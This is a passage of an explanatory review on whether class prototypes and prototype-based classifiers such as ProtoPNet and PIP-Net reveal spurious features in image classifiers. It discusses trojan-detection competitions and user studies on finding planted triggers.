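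The result is less striking for the earliest layers than for the middle ones. Early layers respond to edges and simple textures, and a picture could represent a class well without having typical edges. In these layers, photographs of the same class are also barely more alike than photographs of different classes. If the gap between s_same and s_diff is only 0.02, a difference of 0.01 covers half of the normalized scale. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the gap was under 0.01, but a slightly larger gap causes nearly the same problem. The middle layers matter more because they respond to parts of objects, and a useful visualization of a class should share those parts with photographs of the class.

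### What the highest and lowest points guarantee

Better visualizations might pass this check, so Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a perfect search could reveal. Let f(x) be a model's output for the picture x, such as the probability of a class, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perfect search would find the picture x_max with the highest output, f_max, and the picture x_min with the lowest output, f_min. Someone then uses these two pictures and their outputs to predict f(x) for every other picture.

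One simple strategy is to ignore the pictures and always guess the midpoint, (f_min + f_max) / 2. Since no output lies outside the range, this guess is never wrong by more than half the range:

|f(x) − (f_min + f_max) / 2| ≤ (f_max − f_min) / 2 for every x

The theorem is that no strategy can guarantee anything better. Let D be any rule for turning the four pieces of information into a prediction D(x) for each picture. For every neural network f, there is another network f′ with the same x_min, x_max, f_min and f_max such that

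max over x of |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

The reason is easy to see with a single input between 0 and 1. Take the functions

f(x) = x¹⁰ and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰

Both f and g are lowest at x = 0, where they equal 0, and highest at x = 1, where they equal 1, so a perfect search would return the same information for both. But at x = 0.5, f is about 0.001 and g is about 0.999. A prediction of 0.5 is wrong by about 0.499 for both, and any other prediction is wrong by more for one of them. The search results don't even show whether the output at x = 0.5 is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The proof uses functions made of straight segments, which make the error exactly half the range.

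Knowing that a function is a neural network does not guarantee that its prototype shows how it classifies ordinary inputs, because a large enough network can reproduce any piecewise linear function. Knowing that the network fits its training data as well as possible does not guarantee this either, because each of these functions is the best fit for some dataset. Geirhos and colleagues examined a series of stronger assumptions to find out which would provide a guarantee.

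| What is known about the function | Can its extremes reliably predict its other values? | Can they reliably tell whether a value is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It consists of straight segments | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (curves upward) | No, but the largest error may shrink to a quarter of the range | No |
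| It can't be steeper than a known limit L | No | Only if L is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

With one input, a weighted sum plus a constant is a straight line, so its values at two points determine it everywhere. With two inputs, two points are not enough. For example, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ are both 0 at (0, 1) and both 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. The prototype of the four-pixel cat classifier was uninformative for a similar reason.

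The limit on steepness is the most relevant of these assumptions for real networks. Suppose a function of one input rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. If its slope can't exceed 1, it must be a straight line. If the slope can reach 2, the function can stay at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climb to 1, or climb first and then stay at 1, so the values at the extremes again guarantee no better estimate than the midpoint between them. Ordinary image classifiers are very steep, as invisible changes to the pixels can change their logits a lot. Networks trained to resist such changes, like the one Neuhaus and colleagues used to find the hummingbird feeder, tend to be less steep.

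But even a robust network's response can vary a great deal around a high-scoring picture, as *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) shows. For 12 class outputs of a robust ResNet50, two searches started from ten photographs per class that strongly activated the output. One looked for similar pictures that silenced the output, and the other looked for very different pictures that kept it equally active. Both succeeded, as they had when started from generated pictures. A high-scoring picture therefore doesn't show how far the model's response extends around it or what else would cause the same response.

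Prototypes may still be useful in practice, because the theorem concerns the worst case. For every network that a prototype describes well, there is another that it describes badly, but training may produce the first kind much more often. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave it as an open problem, but they note that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce. Finding a wrong concept also requires much less than predicting every output. A person who sees a feeder in a hummingbird prototype only needs to guess correctly that feeders also raise the hummingbird logit in ordinary photographs.

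The theory also suggests that features that behave more like weighted sums should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues found some evidence of this in 84 units of Inception-V1. Units were somewhat easier for people to interpret when the search for their visualization changed direction less at the start (a rank correlation of −0.36 between changes of direction and interpretability). A second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, was not related to interpretability.

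### The reply from Prototype Generation

Tagade and Rumbelow accept path similarity as a reasonable test and argue that better pictures can pass it. They made prototypes for 11 randomly chosen classes and compared the activity each one caused with the average activity over 100 photographs of its class. They also compared the activity caused by individual photographs with the same average. The table shows the rank correlations, averaged over all layers.

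| Network | Prototype | Photographs of the same class | Photographs of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Inception-V1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

These averages put the prototypes at about 1.4 for ResNet-18 and 1.6 for Inception-V1 on the normalized scale, so by this measure they are more typical of the class than real photographs are. The standard deviations are 0.05 to 0.07, so the difference between prototypes and photographs of the same class is small compared with the spread. The difference between prototypes and photographs of other classes is larger.

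Tagade and Rumbelow define a prototype more strictly. In every layer, its rank correlation must be at least as high as that of any individual photograph. Averaged over the 11 classes, this held in 38 of ResNet-18's 67 layers and 147 of Inception-V1's 224. They also measured the total difference in activity, which takes magnitude into account. By this measure, the prototypes were closer to the average than individual photographs were in 55 of 67 layers and 150 of 223.

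For three classes, they also give results for the older method on the same scale:

| Class (ResNet-18) | Tagade and Rumbelow's method | Reimplementation of the 2017 method |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquito net | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Alaskan malamute | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Flute | 0.54 | 0.31 |

All three of the older visualizations fall below 0.41, the average for photographs of other classes. This agrees with the findings of Geirhos and colleagues and suggests that the failure is specific to one method of generating pictures. There are only three examples, but the differences are large.

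Tagade and Rumbelow respond to the theorem by arguing that test sets offer no guarantee either. Two models can give the same answers on every test picture and still differ on a future one.

Test accuracy and prototypes are both limited evidence of how a model judges ordinary pictures, but test accuracy is the stronger of the two. If a model gets 90% of 1,000 randomly chosen test pictures right, its accuracy on all pictures from the same source is very probably between 88% and 92%. A prototype doesn't support a similar estimate for any source of pictures. The two are closer in strength for pictures that the source lacks, such as feeders without birds, because test accuracy guarantees nothing about those pictures and a prototype can at least suggest which ones to try.

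### How much a high similarity proves

Tagade and Rumbelow tuned their random transformations for path similarity on one class, goldfish, in ResNet-18, which is one reason for caution. This tuning probably did not inflate the reported averages much, since goldfish was not among the 11 test classes and the result on Inception-V1 was similar. But when people select a method for its score on a measure, a high score is weaker evidence of what the measure is supposed to indicate. For example, the tuned settings might produce typical activity in units that hardly affect the class's logit.

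The comparison with an average also favors pictures that blend several kinds of photograph. Suppose a layer has four units and a class has three photographs, with activities (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). The photographs share one feature, and each has another of its own. Any two photographs have a rank correlation of 0, and each has a rank correlation of 0.58 with their average. A picture that activates the first unit strongly and the other three weakly and equally has a correlation of 1 with the average, although it doesn't closely resemble any of the photographs. A "grocery store" prototype that mixed fruit, a cashier and a storefront could score well in the same way.

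Comparing pictures in pairs, as Geirhos and colleagues did, does not remove this advantage. The blended picture has a correlation of 0.58 with each photograph, while the photographs have a correlation of 0 with each other. A score above that of real photographs therefore does not show that the network treats a prototype as an especially good photograph. The prototype may score higher only because it lacks the details that make each photograph different.

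Comparing each prototype with the averages for other classes would be a useful control. In ResNet-18, photographs from other classes have a correlation of 0.41 with a class's average, compared with 0.50 for photographs from that class, so most of the 0.50 seems to come from features that nearly all photographs share. Those features could also raise a prototype's correlation. If the flute prototype resembled the average for mosquito nets almost as much as the average for flutes, we could learn little about flutes from its correlation of 0.54. Tagade and Rumbelow don't report this comparison.

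Even a prototype that passes every such control can hide a spurious feature. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of training data in which every cow stands on grass. A unit might respond only to grass, while its visualization shows realistic cows on grass. The visualization would pass the check because it causes much the same activity as the photographs, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Geirhos and colleagues therefore call the check necessary but not sufficient for a reliable visualization.

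It is debatable whether checking that a prototype causes activity similar to that of ordinary inputs is necessary for finding wrong concepts. If a model has learned to treat feeders as evidence of hummingbirds, its hummingbird prototype could be a picture of a feeder with no bird. Most of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs show no feeder, so this prototype would probably cause activity unlike theirs and might score badly on the check. Yet it would reveal the model's error more clearly than a picture of a typical hummingbird would.

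A better check for this purpose might compare how much each feature contributes to the class's logit, instead of how active it is. Dreyer and colleagues found that classifying photographs by these contributions gave the right class about twice as often as classifying them by activity. A prototype would then be suspect if its logit came mostly from features that contribute little in real photographs, even if its overall activity looked natural.

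More recent methods have made prototypes look more like photographs without settling the dispute. Görgün and colleagues, who developed VITAL, plotted the activity near the end of a network for photographs and generated pictures of five dog breeds. The photographs formed a separate cluster for each breed, while the older Fourier visualizations all landed in one spot away from every photograph. The VITAL pictures fell in the middle of the right clusters. But VITAL is designed to make a picture's activity match that of photographs, so the match isn't independent evidence that the picture shows what the network uses. Pictures from DeepInversion, another method that uses statistics of a network's activity, also fell in the right clusters, although it was hard to recognize a dog in them.

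### Features that a maximum leaves out

A prototype can also correctly show the input with the highest logit and still omit something that causes errors. In the earlier invented example, a hummingbird adds 6 points and a feeder adds 4, so adding a feeder to the picture raises the score if there is room for it. But if the picture has space for only four objects and each additional bird adds 6 points, the best picture has four birds and a logit of 24. Replacing one bird with a feeder would lower the logit to 22. The prototype would therefore show no feeder, even though a picture of a feeder alone would still be classified as a hummingbird, because its logit of 4 is higher than the best rival class's 3.

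*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes an image classifier with deliberately implanted faults, called trojans, each of which makes the network tend to output a particular wrong class when a trigger appears. The organizers knew all the triggers but kept four of them secret. These four were ordinary objects that worked between 17.6% and 40% of the time. For example, a spoon sometimes made the network output "lawn mower".

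Tagade and Rumbelow entered with a modified version of their method and identified three of the four secret triggers: the spoon, a carrot and a chair. For the fourth, a potted plant, they guessed a Christmas tree. This is good evidence that prototypes can reveal features that affect a model's output on other pictures. But the entrants knew that these classes had hidden triggers, which made the task easier than looking for a fault in an ordinary model.

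They also had to change their method to get this result. When they maximized the logit, the stronger features from normal training tended to hide subtle ones, including the triggers. They therefore replaced the logit with an objective based on cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, and rewarded variety among the pictures. The stronger features still tended to dominate, and the researchers thought the method might be hard to use for finding trojans on a large scale.

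Two other entries identified all four triggers. One, by Angus Nicolson, measured how sensitive each class was to a long list of named concepts, then looked for concepts that affected the altered network but not an ordinary one. This comparison excluded the strong natural features that had displaced the triggers in the prototypes. It requires a comparable network without the fault, which may not exist if the fault comes from training data that the networks share.

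Searching for a maximum can also exaggerate a feature's importance. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports that, in a model that predicts brain activity, a generated picture activated the model's version of a brain area that responds to faces about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did. The paper warns that this doesn't mean the model treats the picture as a face in any everyday sense. Similarly, a logit far above that of any photograph doesn't imply that the features in the picture have much influence at ordinary strengths.

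### Suggesting and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a model but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and on their conference poster they describe generating hypotheses as the best use of visualizations. They also advise combining visualizations with other methods, such as looking at the photographs that most activate a unit. Those photographs pass the path-similarity check automatically, but the argument behind the theorem applies to them too, because functions with the same few highest points can still differ everywhere else.

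An example with made-up error rates shows how much this distinction can matter. Neuhaus and colleagues found spurious features in 233 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Suppose that prototypes reveal the spurious feature in 60% of those classes and falsely suggest a spurious feature in 10% of the others.

| | Spurious feature | No spurious feature | Share with a spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious prototype | 140 | 77 | 65% |
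| Normal-looking prototype | 93 | 690 | 12% |

A suspicious prototype would raise the chance of a spurious feature from 23% to 65%. This is enough to justify collecting a few photographs, which would expose most of the false alarms. A normal-looking prototype would lower the chance only to 12%, and 93 classes with such prototypes would still have a spurious feature. Nobody knows the real rates, but a normal-looking prototype would be strong evidence that a class has no spurious feature only if the method missed very few of them.

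Tagade and Rumbelow took the exploratory approach when they studied academic gowns, testing the prototypes' suggestions on photographs. But they also write that such methods let developers verify that a model has learned sensible features and will therefore perform reliably. Neither path similarity nor the competition result supports this stronger claim. It is even harder to defend when the developer has a reason to hide a fault, because Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone who controls a model can make its visualizations misleading while barely changing its behavior on ordinary photographs.

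## Classifiers that decide by comparing images with prototypes

Many doubts about prototypes arise because people make them from a trained model that doesn't use them to classify images. Some classifiers instead store prototypes and calculate every class score by comparing the image with them. The best-known design is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That* and tested on photographs of 200 bird species. Each species has ten prototypes, which are small patches of training photographs, such as a woodpecker's head.

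### How ProtoPNet scores a photograph

1. An ordinary convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell has a list of numbers (128, 256 or 512 of them) for the features at that spot.
2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The model calculates the squared distance between the prototype and every cell, takes the smallest one, d², and converts it into a similarity score:

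   s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

   where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero.
3. The model multiplies each similarity score by a weight and adds up the results to get the class's logit.

For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the similarity scores were 6.499 for a stored head and 4.392 for a stored wing.

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the network and the prototypes together, so that each photograph has a cell close to some prototype of its own class and no cell close to a prototype of another class. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from the training photographs of its class, so that people can look at a real patch. The third readjusts the weights, which start at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others, and pushes the negative ones toward zero.

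In a made-up example, a hummingbird class has three prototypes (a head, a wing and a feeder), each with a weight of 1. If ε is 0.0001, squared distances of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 give similarity scores of 4.6, 2.4, 1.1 and 0.7.

| Photograph | Head | Wing | Feeder | Hummingbird logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird at a feeder | 2.4 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Hummingbird at a flower | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
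| Feeder without a bird | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 6.0 |

The feeder provides 57% of the logit for the first photograph. If the highest-scoring other class scores 5, the model outputs "hummingbird" for the feeder without a bird but not for the bird at the flower.

The second premise in the argument for prototypes was that they show what drives the model on ordinary inputs. This is largely true of ProtoPNet because it computes every logit as a weighted sum of similarities to the prototypes. A feeder can affect the logit only by resembling one of them. Each prototype also has its own term in the sum, so a strong feature can't hide a weaker one, as it can in a single generated picture.

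The design usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNets on six standard networks and compared them with the originals. Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 3.5 points for four of the networks and rose by 1.5 and 2.9 points for the two oldest designs.

They also describe an automatic way to remove prototypes that show only background. It discards a prototype if the training patches closest to it come from several classes. This probably wouldn't remove the feeder prototype. If only the hummingbird photographs contain feeders, the closest patches all come from one class, just as they would for a real part of the bird. So a person still has to check the prototypes and decide which ones don't belong.

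### When a patch looks right but the match is wrong

ProtoPNet compares image patches using lists of numbers that an ordinary network produces, and two patches can have similar lists without looking alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* by changing bird photographs by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, too little for a person to notice. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph, but in the altered one it matched the bird's stomach even more strongly. The model still identified the species correctly.

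They then tried to move the match for any of the five most similar prototypes in each of 200 photographs. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93% with another. Training the networks to resist such changes reduced the rates to 34% and 27%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 percentage points.

Such alterations require someone to interfere with the photograph. A second experiment is more worrying because the fault could arise by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if photographs came from different sources. One ProtoPNet classified 80.2% of the test photographs correctly when those of the same 100 species were compressed, but only 44.8% when none were. If accuracy on the other 100 species stayed at about 80%, accuracy on these 100 must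 have dropped to roughly 10%.

The prototypes gave no useful sign of this. They showed recognizable parts of birds, and the matches looked sensible, but the similarity scores fell sharply when the researchers removed the compression. The prototypes were part of the calculation, so the second premise held. The third failed because a person looking at the patch would see a bird's head and not the compression traces that made it match. Randomly compressing photographs of all species during training mostly fixed the problem, but someone would have to suspect compression to try this.

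Prototypes can be hard to interpret even when nobody has tampered with the data. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, found that five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe showed its neck. A prototype of a snowmobile's skis also matched wheels, tracks and whole vehicles. The difficulty arises partly because each cell's numbers depend on a much larger area of the photograph than the box ProtoPNet displays. For one merganser prototype, the box was on the back of the bird's head, but a method that traces relevance back to the pixels highlighted the beak.

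In *Beyond Patches*, Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) blame some of these problems on the small, fixed size of the patches, and propose a model that learns which regions to use. However, their model also adds features from outside those regions directly to the class scores. A feeder could then raise the hummingbird logit without resembling any prototype, so the model loses some of ProtoPNet's main advantage.

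### Removing prototypes that people reject

If a wrong concept does appear among the prototypes, a person can point to it and have the model corrected. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, built a procedure called ProtoPDebug for this:

1. For each prototype, show a person the training photographs that match it best, with the matching areas highlighted.
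2. If the person rejects a match, cut out that area and add it to a list of forbidden concepts. The person can also mark good matches for the model to keep.
3. Train the model further, with a penalty for prototypes that resemble anything on the forbidden list and a reward for those that resemble the good matches.
4. Repeat until the person finds nothing to reject.

The first test used five bird species. Colored squares were added to the training photographs of three of them, but not to the test photographs. Rejecting one example per square raised performance to that of a network trained without squares. An earlier method, which requires people to mark the relevant pixels in individual photographs, did not reach that level even when every training photograph was marked.

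In a second test, Bontempelli and colleagues used natural backgrounds and chose five species for which the background mattered a lot. The first prototypes included branches for two species and sky for another. After the person rejected the branches, a prototype for one species showed a chain instead, so it took another round of corrections to get an acceptable set. The average F1 score, which combines the share of a model's answers for a class that are right with the share of the class's members it finds, rose from 0.56 to 0.62. The share of the prototypes' response that fell on the bird rose from 68% to 88%. The gains would probably be smaller for most other species, because the researchers selected these five for their problems.

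The third test was detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, where earlier networks had relied on marks and other traces of how the images were made. The training set had 250 positive and 7,390 negative X-rays, and the test X-rays came from other collections. F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54, a large improvement, but the final model may still be poor. Of the 1,744 test X-rays, 597 were positive, so labeling every X-ray positive would give an F1 of 0.51 for the positive class. This comparison would not apply if the reported score averages both classes, which it may.

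PIP-Net is a later design meant to make prototypes agree better with human perception. *PIP-Net* (2023) criticizes earlier models because a single prototype could refer to several different things. PIP-Net first learns groups of similar patches without using class labels, then learns how much each group counts toward each class. It sets most of these weights to zero, which leaves fewer prototypes to inspect. If an image contains no relevant prototype, all class scores are zero and the model gives no answer.

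Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, used PIP-Net on a skin cancer dataset with a known shortcut. Half the images of benign lesions contain a colored patch for calibrating the camera, and none of the malignant ones do. They identified 43 prototypes that overlapped these patches and set the prototypes' weights to zero.

| Test images | Correct before | Correct after |
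|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Benign, with a colored patch | 100% | 99.9% |
| Malignant | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with a colored patch pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |

The correction removed nearly all of the patches' effect and needed no retraining. But the researchers already knew about the shortcut, and they picked out the prototypes using masks that showed where the patches were. The result is therefore good evidence that prototypes can help remove a shortcut, but weaker evidence that they can reveal one.

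The hip X-rays from a Dutch hospital are a better example of discovery. Nauta and colleagues looked through the 42 prototypes that counted toward "fracture" and found that 20 responded only to one X-ray view. The hospital uses this view only for emergency room patients who can't move, many of whom have a broken hip. After the researchers disabled the 20 prototypes, the model gave no answer for about half of the images with that view.

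They conclude that for those images the model had relied only on the view. That is plausible, but a fracture may also look different from that angle, so some of the disabled prototypes could have contained real evidence of one. X-rays of unbroken hips taken from the same angle would help to settle this. The experiment also shows that if prototypes are disabled without further training, the model may have no other evidence to use. ProtoPDebug trains the model further, but the model may then learn a new shortcut, like the chain that replaced the branches.

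Prototypes can also reveal mistakes in the data. In a set of ankle X-rays, one prototype for "fracture" showed casts and splints. Patients wearing these had come for follow-up visits, which the researchers had meant to exclude from the dataset.

It is unclear how well PIP-Net works on medical images with many possible labels. Its developers designed it to sort natural photographs into many classes, but each dataset in the medical study had only two. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) reports that PIP-Net, when trained on chest X-rays with 14 labels, made meaningful predictions for only two, though another training setup might do better.

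### Checking what a named concept means

A prototype shows a person what the model compares an image with, but it has no name. Concept bottleneck models instead first predict named concepts, such as "has stripes", and then predict the class from these concepts alone. They learn from labels for both the concepts and the classes.

These labels don't guarantee that the model has learned the concepts they name. If all the striped animals in the training photographs stand in tall grass, the model can get "has stripes" right by detecting grass. Its explanation for "zebra" would still list stripes and wouldn't reveal the mistake. The learned concept again differs from the intended one, but the mismatch is now one step earlier in the model.

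Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, combine the two approaches. Their model works as follows:

1. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts, such as the hair and nose in a photograph of a face, and hides everything else.
2. The model compares each part with all its prototypes and converts the similarities into probabilities q_j that add up to one.
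3. Each prototype j has a probability π_jl for every concept l. The probability that the part has concept l is the weighted average

   p_l = q_1 π_1l + q_2 π_2l + … + q_m π_ml

   where m is the number of prototypes.
4. The model rounds each concept's probability to yes or no, then predicts the class from these answers.

For example, suppose a part matches the red sphere prototype with probability 0.9 and the blue cube prototype with probability 0.1. If "red" has probability 0.95 for the red sphere and 0.05 for the blue cube, its probability for the part is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, so the classifier labels the part red.

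A person can check the concepts in a table that shows each prototype's picture next to its concepts. If a picture of grass appeared next to "has stripes", the mistake would be obvious. The person can also compare all the prototypes that share a concept. In a model of faces, the prototypes for "brown hair" had different hairstyles, which suggests that hairstyle didn't matter. Some rows are harder to judge, such as a nose that the model labels both "big" and "pointy".

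Two features of the design help the pictures represent the prototypes accurately. Halfway through training, the model replaces each prototype with the most similar part of a real training image. It also calculates each prototype's numbers from its picture, so they can't contain information that isn't in the picture. But a picture can contain information that people can't see, so compression traces could probably still mislead someone reading the table.

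To test corrections to prototypes, Colamonaco and colleagues used images of pairs of colored handwritten digits. In the training data, they relabeled 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s. Some prototypes then showed one digit but had the label of another. Deleting these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labeled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%. Correcting their labels instead raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%, compared with 99.2% when the model was trained on correct labels.

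This shows that a person can repair the model by editing the table. But the test is fairly easy, because anyone can see that a 3 is not a 1. And because the fault was wrong labels rather than a spurious feature like the grass, the experiment doesn't show that people would find a natural shortcut this way.

On the digits, the model was as accurate as an ordinary concept bottleneck model. On photographs of faces, it was less accurate, scoring 78.5% on concepts compared with the ordinary model's 81.3%, and 83.0% on the final task compared with 84.0%. More prototypes can improve accuracy, but they make the table longer, and the face model already had 120. The method also needs a way to cut the images into parts and concept labels for the training images, although another model can supply the labels.

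The main drawback of all these designs is that developers must train the classifier this way from the start. An ordinary classifier already in use has no stored prototypes to inspect or disable. Its developers could train a prototype-based model on the same data, which might reveal some of the same faults. But the prototypes would be part of only the new model's calculations, so the developers would still have to test the original for each suspected fault.

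## Whether people notice flaws they were not looking for

A prototype helps only if the person looking at it notices something wrong, ideally something nobody had suspected. Most people who have noticed faults this way were researchers looking for them, and nobody knows how many they missed. Studies that use networks with known faults can measure how often people miss them. In the most relevant study, people who saw pictures from the best method picked the right fault from a list of eight slightly less than half the time. Nobody seems to have measured how often people find a fault in a class prototype without such a list.

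### Twelve planted associations

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested people on a ResNet50 that contained twelve false associations, each linking a trigger to a randomly chosen ImageNet class. A trigger could be a small picture pasted into a photograph (a patch trigger), a style applied to the whole photograph (a style trigger), or an ordinary object in the scene (a natural trigger).

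| Kind | Trigger and resulting class | How often it works |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji: bullfrog; clownfish: albatross; green star (on wallets): orangutan; strawberry (on red wolves): goose | 92% to 98% |
| Style | Jaguar: vizsla; elephant skin: ice cream; jellybeans (on piggy banks): ruler; wood grain (on ladles): capuchin | 82% to 100% |
| Natural object | Fork: cicada; apple: bucket; sandwich: cellphone; donut: spoonbill | 31% to 43% |

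The natural triggers are the most like a hummingbird feeder, and they are also the weakest.

Seven of the nine methods in the test came from earlier work:

- Four were versions of feature visualization. Two of them maximized the class's logit, so their pictures are class prototypes. The other two maximized the ten internal features that did most to raise that logit. One version of each kind adjusted Fourier waves, as Olah and colleagues did. The other used a CPPN, a small network that calculates the color of each pixel from its position.
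- Adversarial patches are small pictures that a search adjusts until the network outputs the class wherever someone pastes them.
- Robust feature-level adversaries are similar patches, but an image generator draws them, which makes them look more like real things.
- TABOR is a method for recovering planted triggers, with penalties that favor small and simple ones.

The researchers added two methods of their own. One retrains the image generator to produce many different patches. The other, SNAFUE, starts with patches from the generator and searches 265,457 natural pictures for those that cause similar activity in the network. It pastes the 300 closest matches into photographs and keeps the ten that most increase the probability of the class.

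A thousand people took part in the survey. Nine groups of 100 each saw pictures from a different method, and a tenth group of 100 saw pictures from all nine. For each association, a person looked at ten pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

The prototypes made with a CPPN were among the four best methods on average, along with SNAFUE and the two that use an image generator. None of them got people above 50%. In their report on the later competition, Casper and colleagues put the best rate at 49%. If everyone who failed to recognize a trigger guessed at random, the share r who did recognize it would satisfy

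0.49 = r + (1 − r) / 8

which makes r about 42%.

The Fourier prototypes were among the worst, and Casper and colleagues saw no compelling evidence that they helped at all. The Fourier and CPPN prototypes maximized the same logits of the same network, so whether people could recognize anything in them depended on how the images were generated. People who miss a flaw in one kind of prototype may therefore still see it in another.

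Pictures of internal features helped less than pictures of the class's logit. A network usually recognizes something through several features at once, and many of the ten features had little to do with the trigger. People did best when shown the pictures from all nine methods, though the lead was within the margin of error.

No method helped people find the style triggers. The methods may also fail to reveal faults such as texture bias, which affect the look of a whole picture and involve no object that a person could name.

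Finding a natural fault is probably harder than this test. People in the survey chose from a list that included the right answer, and planted associations tend to be stronger than those a network picks up by accident. Multiple choice can also make a useless picture look helpful. TABOR's pictures were close to random noise, but Casper and colleagues suspect that in some cases the noise looked more like the right option than the others. On the other hand, the participants couldn't test their guesses on the network, as a developer would.

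SNAFUE also found faults that nobody had planted. Pasting a cat into a photograph of an envelope could make a ResNet-18 output "carton", which fits the photographs of cats in cartons that PCX found in ImageNet. Pasting young children into photographs of tandem bicycles could make the network output "tricycle". But when the researchers put the four patch triggers among the candidate pictures, SNAFUE selected the right one in only two of the four cases.

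### Heatmaps and an edge detector

The same researchers tested 16 heatmap methods. They gave these methods an advantage by using photographs that already contained a patch trigger. They measured how well each heatmap matched the trigger's true location for 100 photographs and two networks. Their baseline was an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a photograph and ignores the network.

Most of the methods struggled to beat the edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the photograph at a time and records how much the output changes, did so consistently, though five others were modestly better on average. A heatmap that is no better than an edge detector may still look convincing, because an edge detector will also mark the strong edges of a pasted patch.

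Casper and colleagues conclude that generated pictures work better than heatmaps while needing less input, since they require no photograph of the trigger. The comparison is only rough, because they scored the heatmaps by their overlap with the trigger and the generated pictures by people's answers. We therefore don't know how many triggers people would have named from the heatmaps.

### The later competition

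The 2024 competition invited new methods that could beat 49% on the same twelve associations. Jieun Yun and colleagues set a record by modifying the retrained image generator. The results page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, lists Tagade and Rumbelow's prototypes last of the four featured entries.

Tagade and Rumbelow named three of the four secret triggers themselves, so their pictures contained useful information, but survey participants may have found it harder to see. Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that stronger constraints could make features easier to recognize.

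The class's normal features can hide a trigger in a plain prototype, and the other three featured entries all had some way of setting those features aside. Yun's team and Hayden Moore's team penalized patches that resembled the class, while Angus Nicolson used the comparison with an ordinary network. For finding faults, a picture that scores high without looking like the class is probably more useful than the picture with the highest score.

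People can also mistake a normal association for the fault they are looking for. A fifth entrant, using SNAFUE, guessed that the secret trigger for "punching bag" was "boxing gloves", but it was a potted plant. Boxing gloves may well raise the logit for "punching bag", and the entrant could not tell from the pictures that they were not the planted trigger.

By the end of the competition, several methods had helped people find all the patch and natural triggers. The style triggers remained elusive.

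### When nobody has warned the viewer

Participants in these tests knew they were looking for a trigger. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) compared people who had been warned with people who had not. It tested heatmaps, concept scores (which measure how strongly a class responds to a concept someone has named) and lists of the training examples that most influenced an output, but not prototypes.

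Researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they added a signal to one class, either a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to pictures of other classes switched the output to the class that had the signal in training more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

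In the user study, 200 participants rated whether they would recommend using a dog breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
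| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw an explanation rated the faulty model 3, a point lower than people who saw none, but they didn't reject it. Those who saw training examples as the explanation also rated the sound model 3, so the lower rating may only reflect general caution. The only group that rejected the faulty model had received both a warning and the concept scores, which identify the spurious signal by name.

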